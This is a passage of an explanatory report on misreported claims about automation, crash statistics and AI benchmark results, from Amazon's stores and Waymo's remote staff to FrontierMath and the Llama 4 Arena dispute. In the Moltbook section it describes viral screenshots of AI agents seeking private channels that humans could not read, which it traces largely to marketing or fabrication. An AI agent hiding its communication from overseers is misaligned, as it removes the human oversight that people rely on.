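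Kumar agreed that Amazon had annotated a significant portion of early transactions in its large shops, but said it did so to train the algorithms, not while generating receipts. Kumar also said the figure of 700 "sounds high", but did not give another.

Receipts could take hours to arrive, partly because of "backup humans", according to a passage from The Information's report that the forum user burningChrome copied from Ars Technica. This counts against Amazon, because labelling for training would not delay a receipt. So in 2022 some people were probably working on purchases before the customer got the bill, often enough for the delay to be noticeable. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports that the remote workforce of more than 1,000 people both labelled video for training and reviewed the cases where the system failed.

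The evidence therefore does not support the claim that a remote cashier watched each shopper, and Kumar's own account does not support the claim that people only labelled data. The share of receipts that needed a person, both in 2022 and when Amazon replied in 2024, is still in dispute. Amazon has the figures and has chosen not to publish them, which makes it hard to sympathise much with its complaint about inaccurate coverage.

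### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold a service for building apps and collapsed in May 2025. Viral posts soon afterwards claimed that its AI assistant, Natasha, was really 700 engineers in India pretending to be a chatbot. Many news sites repeated the claim.

Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, spoke to former employees and reported in June 2025 that Builder.ai's developers had not been impersonating software behind a chat window. The company used hundreds of human developers to build apps for customers, as developers ordinarily do. It also had a team working on AI tools that used commercial language models to generate code.

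The rumour that Builder.ai's chatbot was fake was easy to believe because The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated its use of AI and relied mostly on human engineers. But the company collapsed in 2025 because of a financial scandal, which is better documented than the rumour. Bloomberg reported that Builder.ai had cut its estimate of 2024 sales from $220 million to about $55 million.

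### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, about the staff who help the cars remotely, and Peña said that some of them worked in the Philippines. Peña also told the senators that these staff "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles" (SFist, 2026).

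Some coverage left out the second half of the answer. Tech Newsday's *Autonomous robotaxis still rely on overseas human operators, Waymo admits* (2026) said Peña had admitted that control "can be handed off to remote drivers", the reverse of the testimony. The technology site TechSpot described cars "switching control" to remote drivers, then corrected this on 10 February, according to *Remote drivers intervene in unusual situations*, a forum copy of the article. The Social Science Research Council's citation library still lists the article as Sims (2026), *Waymo Admits That Its Autopilot Is Often Just Guys from the Philippines*.

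Accurate accounts were available within days. *No, remote operators in the Philippines are not ‘controlling’ Waymo robotaxis* (2026), a short post from The Verge, quoted Peña's denial. Its writer had watched the whole two-hour hearing. Even so, on 16 February the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) wrote to the transport secretary warning that people abroad might have "directly controlled" vehicles on American streets.

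Waymo replied to Markey the next day in a letter, which Hawkins (2026) covered for The Verge in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of global operations, wrote that a car contacts an agent when it meets an ambiguous situation. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving in the meantime, usually resolves the question before anyone answers, and can reject the advice. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for over 3,000 cars. Roughly half the agents are in the Philippines, while a senior team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

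*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a driverless-truck company's reply to Markey, distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person offers information or advice, from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes. Waymo wrote in its own reply that it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

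The staffing figures support Waymo's account. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide about 11,800 hours of work a week. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so agents can spend no more than about 106 seconds on the average ride, which is too little time to drive a taxi across town. They could still give advice often. If each exchange took ten seconds, they could average ten per ride.

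### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post and people can only read. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents that seemed to be founding a religion or asking for private channels that humans could not read. Many readers took the screenshots as evidence of how AI agents behave together without human direction.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, looked into three of the most popular screenshots about private communication. He traced two to people who were marketing messaging apps for AI agents, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could access the site's database. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered on the site, which had no way to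 check whether a poster was an AI.

Agents may still have written some of the posts on their own. The software behind many of them wakes them at regular intervals, and they can then post without anyone approving the text. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses posting times to separate autonomous posts from prompted ones, on the reasoning that an agent left to itself posts at steady intervals and one that a person keeps prompting does not. The study traced none of the viral episodes it examined to a clearly autonomous account, so the evidence of machine behaviour is weakest for the posts that alarmed people most. Timing is indirect evidence, and even a steadily posting agent has an owner who may have told it what sort of character to be.

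### The questions that settle such cases

How automatic a product is depends on who does the task, how often people take part, whether they act before or after the decision, and who can overrule whom. An account of who does the task has to include everybody. Presto's 95% rate failed as a measure of automation because it left out the people who were doing the work.

Companies are least willing to say how often people take part. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies Markey asked refused to disclose this. May Mobility objected that companies measure remote-assistance sessions differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo argued that its raw count of requests for help is "not material", because the software resolves most of them before an agent replies. That is a reasonable point about requests, but it doesn't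 justify withholding another figure Markey asked for, the proportion of sessions ending with human input that changes the car's plan.

If Amazon's staff review a basket after the receipt has gone out, they are measuring the system's accuracy, but if they review it beforehand, they are partly responsible for the receipt's accuracy.

Even within one industry, companies differ in whether remote staff can overrule the car. Markey's office reports that Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, so the correction that restored Waymo's reputation would be false if applied to Tesla. A car that can reject advice may also still follow bad advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a case from January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas,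 stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had its signals on. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Waymo's software can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, but here it presumably asked because it could not interpret the scene with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

Markey's office cites this incident and asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The NTSB's preliminary account places the agent in Novi, Michigan, and the bus was standing still, so neither seems a likely explanation, though investigators have not yet determined the cause. The car stopped correctly, a person gave it a wrong answer, and it acted on that answer, so it would be misleading to report either that a robotaxi ignored a school bus or that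 a remote driver passed one.

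## How reliable are the crash figures used to judge automated driving?

Records from two American agencies make it unusually easy to check claims about automated cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and collects crash reports from their makers. The NTSB, which is investigating the Austin school-bus case, examines individual crashes but does not write rules. The agencies' records are good enough to trace several famous errors to their sources, including two that began at NHTSA.

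### The 40% drop after Autosteer

Autosteer, which keeps a Tesla in its lane, is part of Autopilot, a driver-assistance package whose user must stay ready to take over. In January 2017, after an investigation prompted by a fatal crash in Florida, NHTSA announced that the crash rate of Teslas had dropped by almost 40% after Autosteer installation. Elon Musk quoted the finding in a tweet the same day, and Fortune (2017) reported that the data supported his claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents. According to The Drive, Tesla repeatedly cited the figure to defend itself after later fatal crashes.

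NHTSA divided the number of crashes that set off an airbag by the miles driven, before and after the software was installed. A footnote explained that the "after" rate covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. Even a sound figure would therefore have measured how often cars with the software crashed, rather than how often they crashed while it was on.

NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the miles. Quality Control Systems, a research firm in Maryland, asked for them the following month under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency refused because it thought disclosure would harm Tesla's competitive position. The firm sued and received the spreadsheet in November 2018, 677 days after the announcement.

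Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) traced the drop in the crash rate to missing mileage. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla seems to have instead supplied the last reading before installation and the next one after it. For many cars, one or both readings were blank, or the two were far apart. NHTSA left out the miles it could not assign to the period before or after installation but kept the crashes.

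Missing mileage data can make software appear to prevent crashes when it has no effect. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles without the software and 10,000 miles with it, and have 12 crashes in total in each period. The true rate is 12 crashes per 10 million miles, or 1.2 per million, both before and after. If the "before" mileage of 400 cars is missing but all 12 crashes are still counted, the "before" rate becomes 12 crashes per 6 million miles, or 2.0 per million. The "after" rate is still 1.2, so the software appears to have cut the crash rate by 40%.

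The real data had the same fault:

| Mileage records | Cars | Crashes before | Miles counted before | Crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| No reading before installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
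| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

In the bottom row, the crash rate falls by 39%, from 1.33 per million miles before installation to 0.81 after. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes have no corresponding mileage. In the second row, about 59 million miles fall between the two mileage readings, and NHTSA counted them in neither period. That group's crash rate rose by about 60% after installation if all those miles came before it, but fell by about 77% if they all came after.

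Only the cars in the first row have complete records, and their rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. But NHTSA's data are not good enough to show whether Autosteer made the cars safer or more dangerous. Those cars were 13% of the total, and Quality Control Systems declined to vouch for the data. In its statistical model, cars that drove further were less likely to crash, which may mean that the mileage records are poor. Cars wrecked before Autosteer came out are also missing from the dataset, which could make the "before" rate look too low. The firm also cites insurance research that found 13% fewer collision claims on Teslas with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in injury claims.

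By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". When the re-analysis came out, the agency said it was reviewing the report "with interest". Autocar Professional's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report* included that reply but misreported the correction, saying that airbag deployments had increased "from 0.76 million to 1.21 million" when the whole dataset contained 278.

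### The 94% of crashes that people cause

The 94% figure comes from a respectable source, a NHTSA study of 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. NHTSA sent researchers to the crash scenes between 2005 and 2007, and weighted the sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes. The researchers normally recorded one "critical reason" for each crash, and in 94% of cases they assigned it to a driver. They assigned about 2% each to vehicles and the environment, and the rest were unknown.

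NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) defines the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, often the last failure in a chain. It adds that the term is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault. If a driver on worn tyres takes a badly designed bend too fast, the researcher may record "too fast for the curve" as the critical reason, and the 94% figure then doesn't reflect the tyres or the bend. The researchers also checked vehicles only by eye, so they would have missed most internal faults. A Maine resident nevertheless cited the figures to the state legislature as an argument against vehicle safety inspections.

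Federal officials soon dropped the caveat. NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, told the Washington auto show in January 2016 that a "human mistake" was the critical factor in 94% of fatal crashes, and in the same appearance made the case for autonomous vehicles, according to FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016). The survey had not been limited to fatal crashes. NHTSA's *A Vision for Safety*, a federal policy on automated driving, went further. It called human error the major factor in 94% of fatal crashes and concluded that automated systems could save lives by addressing the "root cause", although the 94% figure referred to the last event in the chain leading to a crash.

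In January 2022, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the 94 percent figure inaccurate and dangerous because it "relieves everybody else of responsibility", including the transport department, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. In Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy said the others who share responsibility include planners, designers, engineers and regulators. Homendy also complained that once the figure appeared on NHTSA's page about automated vehicles, the industry used it to argue that its cars would simply fix human error. NHTSA removed the figure within days.

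Homendy was right about the number, but there is still a case for automated cars. Removing one of a crash's several causes may prevent it, and the last failure is often a good one to remove. Of the driver-related reasons in the survey, 41% were recognition errors such as distraction or not looking properly. A machine that doesn't get distracted might prevent many of those, even on a bad road. The 94% figure can't be used to estimate how many, because it doesn't account for the mistakes that machines would make instead.

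### Nobody at the wheel near Houston

On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, a suburb of Houston, hit a tree and burned, killing two men. The Associated Press article *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) quoted a Harris County constable, Mark Herman, who said the authorities were certain that no one had been driving. Responders had found one body in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. The article added that nobody knew yet whether the driver-assistance system had been on, but the report of an empty driver's seat naturally led readers to conclude that the car had been driving itself.

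The NTSB corrected the story in stages. In its preliminary report in May, the agency explained that Autopilot needs both Autosteer and a cruise control that adjusts to traffic, and warned readers not to draw conclusions yet. In October, after examining the bent steering wheel and reading the car's data recorder, NTSB (2021) announced that both front seats had been occupied when the car crashed.

The final report followed in February 2023. Krisher (2023), in *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved*, reports that a security camera at the driver's home had filmed both men getting into the front. The driver's seat belt was fastened, and someone had used the accelerator in the last five seconds before the crash. The driver apparently moved to the back seat after the impact. Autosteer could not have worked on that street because it had no lane lines. Cruise control could have worked there, but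 only up to 30 mph, and the car reached 67 mph. Shepardson and Jin quote the board's finding that the data showed no use of Autopilot at any time while that owner had the car.

The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* lists the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. The driver's blood alcohol was almost twice the legal limit.

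Herman had inferred where the men sat during the crash from where they were after it. The inference was reasonable but too uncertain to state as fact, and the first official correction took six months. The finding clears Autopilot of blame only for this crash. The same Associated Press article mentioned that the NTSB had criticised Autopilot a year earlier for letting drivers stop paying attention, and the crash in Spring has no bearing on that criticism.

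### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was, and dragged the woman about 20 feet beneath it.

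Early media accounts blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and later published its report, which found that executives had become fixated on correcting this error. They told everyone about the Nissan but left out the dragging. When Cruise issued its first press statement, shortly before one in the morning, its staff apparently did not yet know about the dragging, but more than 100 of them knew by breakfast. At 6:45 a.m., according to Luu's notes on the report, the chief executive and the head of communications discussed changing the statement and decided not to.

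Cruise briefed NHTSA by video call that morning. Its staff planned to let a 45-second video show the dragging and did not mention it themselves, but the connection failed during that part of the video. They had the same problem when they briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles. That afternoon, officials from San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw the video without interruption, noticed the dragging and asked about it.

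The omissions in Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. Federal rules required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* states that Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day report on 3 October and its ten-day report on 11 October. Cruise did not disclose it in a report until 3 November, although it had sent NHTSA the full video on the first day. According to Luu's notes, a paralegal had filed the ten-day report, and nobody had told them to add anything.

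California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In a blog post that day, Cruise claimed that it had proactively shared information, including the full video, with three regulators. One was the California Public Utilities Commission. The official handling the matter there swore that the commission received the video on 19 October in response to a data request, and that Cruise had not offered it before. Cruise employees maintain that the commission had declined an offer.

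The fines came to just over $2.1 million:

- The state commission imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported.
- NHTSA's order of September 2024 added $1.5 million. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and had to amend four of them.
- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, announced in U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors deferred the charge on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement for three years.

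The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive regulators in the briefings. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. Both can be true, because the firm was judging what people said in meetings and the charge concerned the written report. But anyone who cites the firm's finding as conclusive about Cruise's honesty omits the company's later admission.

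### Reporting rules and blacked-out entries

Cruise filed its reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The order covers both driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises (Level 2, such as Autopilot) and automated driving that needs no supervision in at least some conditions (Levels 3 to 5, such as Waymo). A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash just because the software switched off right before impact.

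The order is still in force and was revised in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash that qualified only because a vehicle needed a tow. A fall in reports after that change would therefore not show that the cars had improved.

The order doesn't make companies report how far their cars drive, so its data can't give a crash rate. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise did require that company to report its mileage in every postcode. Espeland (2026) says that *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, a NHTSA presentation based on the crash reports, makes no safety claims. Newspapers that rank companies by their number of reports should be as careful, because a company with many cars will have more crashes to report, and one whose cars transmit data after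 a collision will hear about more of them.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, including the narrative. Tesla did this throughout 2025, so the public file had a notice about confidential business information in place of the crash description. Waymo left its narratives readable. Redaction is usually defended on commercial grounds, and a detailed narrative might help a rival learn how the software behaves. But NHTSA used the same argument to withhold the Autosteer data, which eventually revealed an error in the agency's arithmetic. In the Cruise case, the narrative was the false part of the report because it left out the dragging. If Cruise had been able to redact it, an outsider reading the file could not have noticed the omission.

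### Safer than whom?

Even complete crash and mileage figures need a comparison group, and people disagree about which one to use. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* finds no consensus on how to evaluate automated driving systems or on how much safer they are.

Tesla's quarterly safety reports long compared the crash rate on Autopilot with the average for all American driving. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer, while the national average includes city streets and much older cars. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, and in late 2025 it began to publish separate figures for motorways and other roads for its more advanced driver-assistance system. These steps address some of the problems, but the figures still can't measure how safe the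 car would be without a driver supervising it, because drivers prevent some of the crashes that the software would have had.

Waymo's research is much better. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company reported in 2025 that its cars, in 56.7 million miles without a driver, had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They took the human rate from police records in the cities where Waymo operates and adjusted it for where in those cities its cars drive.

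A raw comparison with human drivers would make Waymo's robotaxis look worse than they are. The cars record every scrape, and federal rules make Waymo report many minor ones, while people often don't call the police after a small collision. Waymo's researchers correct for this by raising the human figure, using a government estimate that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. The correction is reasonable, but the result then depends on the estimate. Crashes with serious injuries are a safer basis for comparison, since few of them go unreported.

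Another objection is that the comparison makes Waymo look safer than it is, because its cars are newer and better maintained than the average human-driven car. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested this in 2024 by comparing liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features, so the age of the cars explains very little of the gap.

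The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so a system can beat it without being safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo argues that the average is what its cars replace. That makes it a fair comparison for judging whether a city gains by having them, but a less useful one for a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi. The company has run simulations in which its software avoided more crashes than a model of a driver who is never impaired and never looks away. Waymo built the model, the simulation and the software, so this is weaker evidence than the insurance claims.

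Most of the people who did this work are Waymo employees or partners, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat it. They can do so because Waymo publishes its crash data and methods. The figures also describe Waymo's whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars, on the roads and in the weather where Waymo chose to operate. They can't be applied to another company or to a snowy city where Waymo has not operated.

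Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare. The United States has roughly 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about 0.7 deaths over the 56.7 million miles in Waymo's study. Even a car no safer than the average driver would be quite likely to cover that distance without a death, and one death would not have shown that the cars were dangerous.

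## Why do headline benchmark results often fail to hold up?

Benchmark scores depend on even more choices than crash rates, which vary with how miles are counted and which drivers are used for comparison. Testers pick a version of the model, set its time limit and number of attempts, and connect it to a harness, the software and tools it uses to work on the tasks. They then mark the results with an answer key, automatic checks or another AI model. Any claim that the model beats most people also depends on which people it is compared with.

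Changing the harness used in a test can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). The foundation that created the test measured both figures, and both are correct.

Some faults push benchmark scores in a predictable direction. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, inflates scores, and so does reporting only the best of many attempts. A faulty answer key usually lowers scores because it marks right answers wrong.

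### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a score of 298 out of 400 and a percentile of "~90th", against 213 and about the 10th percentile for the earlier GPT-3.5. OpenAI cited no source for the bar exam percentiles, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles.

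In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of the claim that GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile. The researchers who ran the test had attributed the figure, in a footnote to a draft paper, to a chart from a recent exam. The best-known such charts come from Illinois, which used to publish one for each sitting. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart, but GPT-4's score is at about the 68th on the July chart.

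Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, there were 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February, compared with 282 in July.

Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile in each group, for the whole exam and for its two halves:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
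|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The last two rows are estimates from a bell curve, because nobody publishes the scores of first-timers separately. Martínez took their average from official data (287.6) and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, 62 of every 100 first-timers score below GPT-4, but 31 of those 62 score below 270, the most common pass mark. Without the people who failed, 69 remain, and GPT-4 beats 31 of them, or 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48th, which its own conversion table assigns to a score of 300, not 298.)

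The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez thinks GPT-4's score should be compared with those of first-timers, or of people who passed if the claim is about lawyers. For a claim about "test takers", first-timers seem the fairest comparison, since a chart that includes repeaters counts some people's failures more than once.

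The 298 is also less certain than it looks. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got almost exactly the same accuracy, 75.6% against 75.7%. But the lawyers who graded the essays reported no official rubric and no training as bar examiners, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland whose scores are unknown. The multiple-choice results also varied with the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when Martínez simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5% when he added worked examples. Those results would put it at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time takers on that half of the exam, so OpenAI's test did not measure the model's best performance.

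GPT-4 still passed comfortably. Among first-time test-takers, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile, so GPT-4 ranked about 60 percentile points higher. The correction doesn't change the more important news, which was how quickly the models had improved.

### o3 and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The problems were unpublished, so they could not have been in any model's training data. A month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them, when no other model had solved 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said on the announcement livestream that this took "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 used an unusual amount of computing power on each problem.

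OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test, according to a TechCrunch article that Business Ghana reposted. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had tuned the released model for cost and everyday usefulness, so it could perform differently from the one in the demonstration. Candid.Technology notes that Epoch AI had also used an updated set of problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports a similar drop on another organisation's reasoning tests. OpenAI's 25% was a true figure, but it came from a model and a computing budget that customers couldn't have.

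By then people had another reason to distrust the score. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and its funding became public only when it announced o3's result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. By January Fortune (2025) was calling the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had the solutions, except for those to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch AI could still have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know.

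A company can have a test's answers without training on them, and the differences between the two models are enough to explain the lower score. But one company did have the answers, and people trust a secret test because they assume that no company has them.

### Llama 4 and the Arena

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings much like those in chess, so a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time.

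In early April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena's leaderboard, which puzzled people who had tried it, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the public release. The entry's name included the word "Experimental", and no rule specifically prohibited customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (listed in AINews).

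Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before the Llama 4 launch. A company that can test many versions and publish only the highest score gains even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating contains some luck and the highest is likely to be one of the luckiest. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of 20 points, the top score would on average be about 20 points too high.

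Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The site, now called Arena, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that picks its best score is exploiting that noise.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' simulations don't settle it, because the paper's summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while its main text reports about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new visitors vote on the released model. Arena is probably closer to the truth about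 the effect of luck. But new votes don't remove the advantage of choosing the version that best suits voters' taste, and they don't help readers if the company then releases a different version.

Most of the lead researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Arena promised to mark the scores of some heavily pre-tested models as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Willison complained that Arena's first response had ignored the main problem, which was that companies could test dozens of versions and leave the poor scores unpublished.

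### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom's website lists which are still open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, restated this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

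Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) explains that "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained solutions. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder misquotes Bloom's word as "misinterpretation", but it fairly points out that finding forgotten papers is useful in itself, especially when different fields use different terms for the same thing.

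Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier" and that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own. The second claim wrongly blames the model, because OpenAI's staff presented the results as new.

The first claim was soon out of date. By August 2026 an OpenAI model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Bloom estimated that AI had solved about three to five Erdős problems of real significance, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The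 proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Bloom was right about what GPT-5 had done in October 2025, but that correction did not show what AI would be able to do in 2026.

### Tests that made models look worse

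In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested "reasoning" models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 15 need 32,767. The models had to write out every move, and their accuracy collapsed at 7 or 8 disks. The researchers treated this as evidence of a limit on reasoning.

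*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that Apple's test had measured whether models could write out very long answers, rather than whether they could reason. In its preliminary tests, several leading models were asked for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were right. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of Apple's puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them.

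Apple's researchers had a good answer to the common objection that the models ran out of room to write. With eight disks, the first mistake came at around the 40th move, long before any length limit. Asking for a program instead is also an imperfect test, because the method appears in many textbooks and a model could have remembered it. So the models of mid-2025 probably did struggle to carry out a long procedure without a mistake, which is a real weakness but a much narrower one than the paper's title suggests.

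FrontierMath also understated what models could do. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of its problems and, allowing for as many as 10%, argued that less than 70% of the benchmark was within reach of models at the time (Epoch AI). In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The corrected version came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of them (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's score on the hardest problems rose from about 35% to 72.5%, but it is a marketing agency's blog post and so a weak source.

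By September, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on those hardest problems. The 70% ceiling and the 2% figure from 2024 describe models that have long been superseded. Epoch AI had limited its claim to the models of the day, but people can easily drop that qualification when they repeat the claim.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

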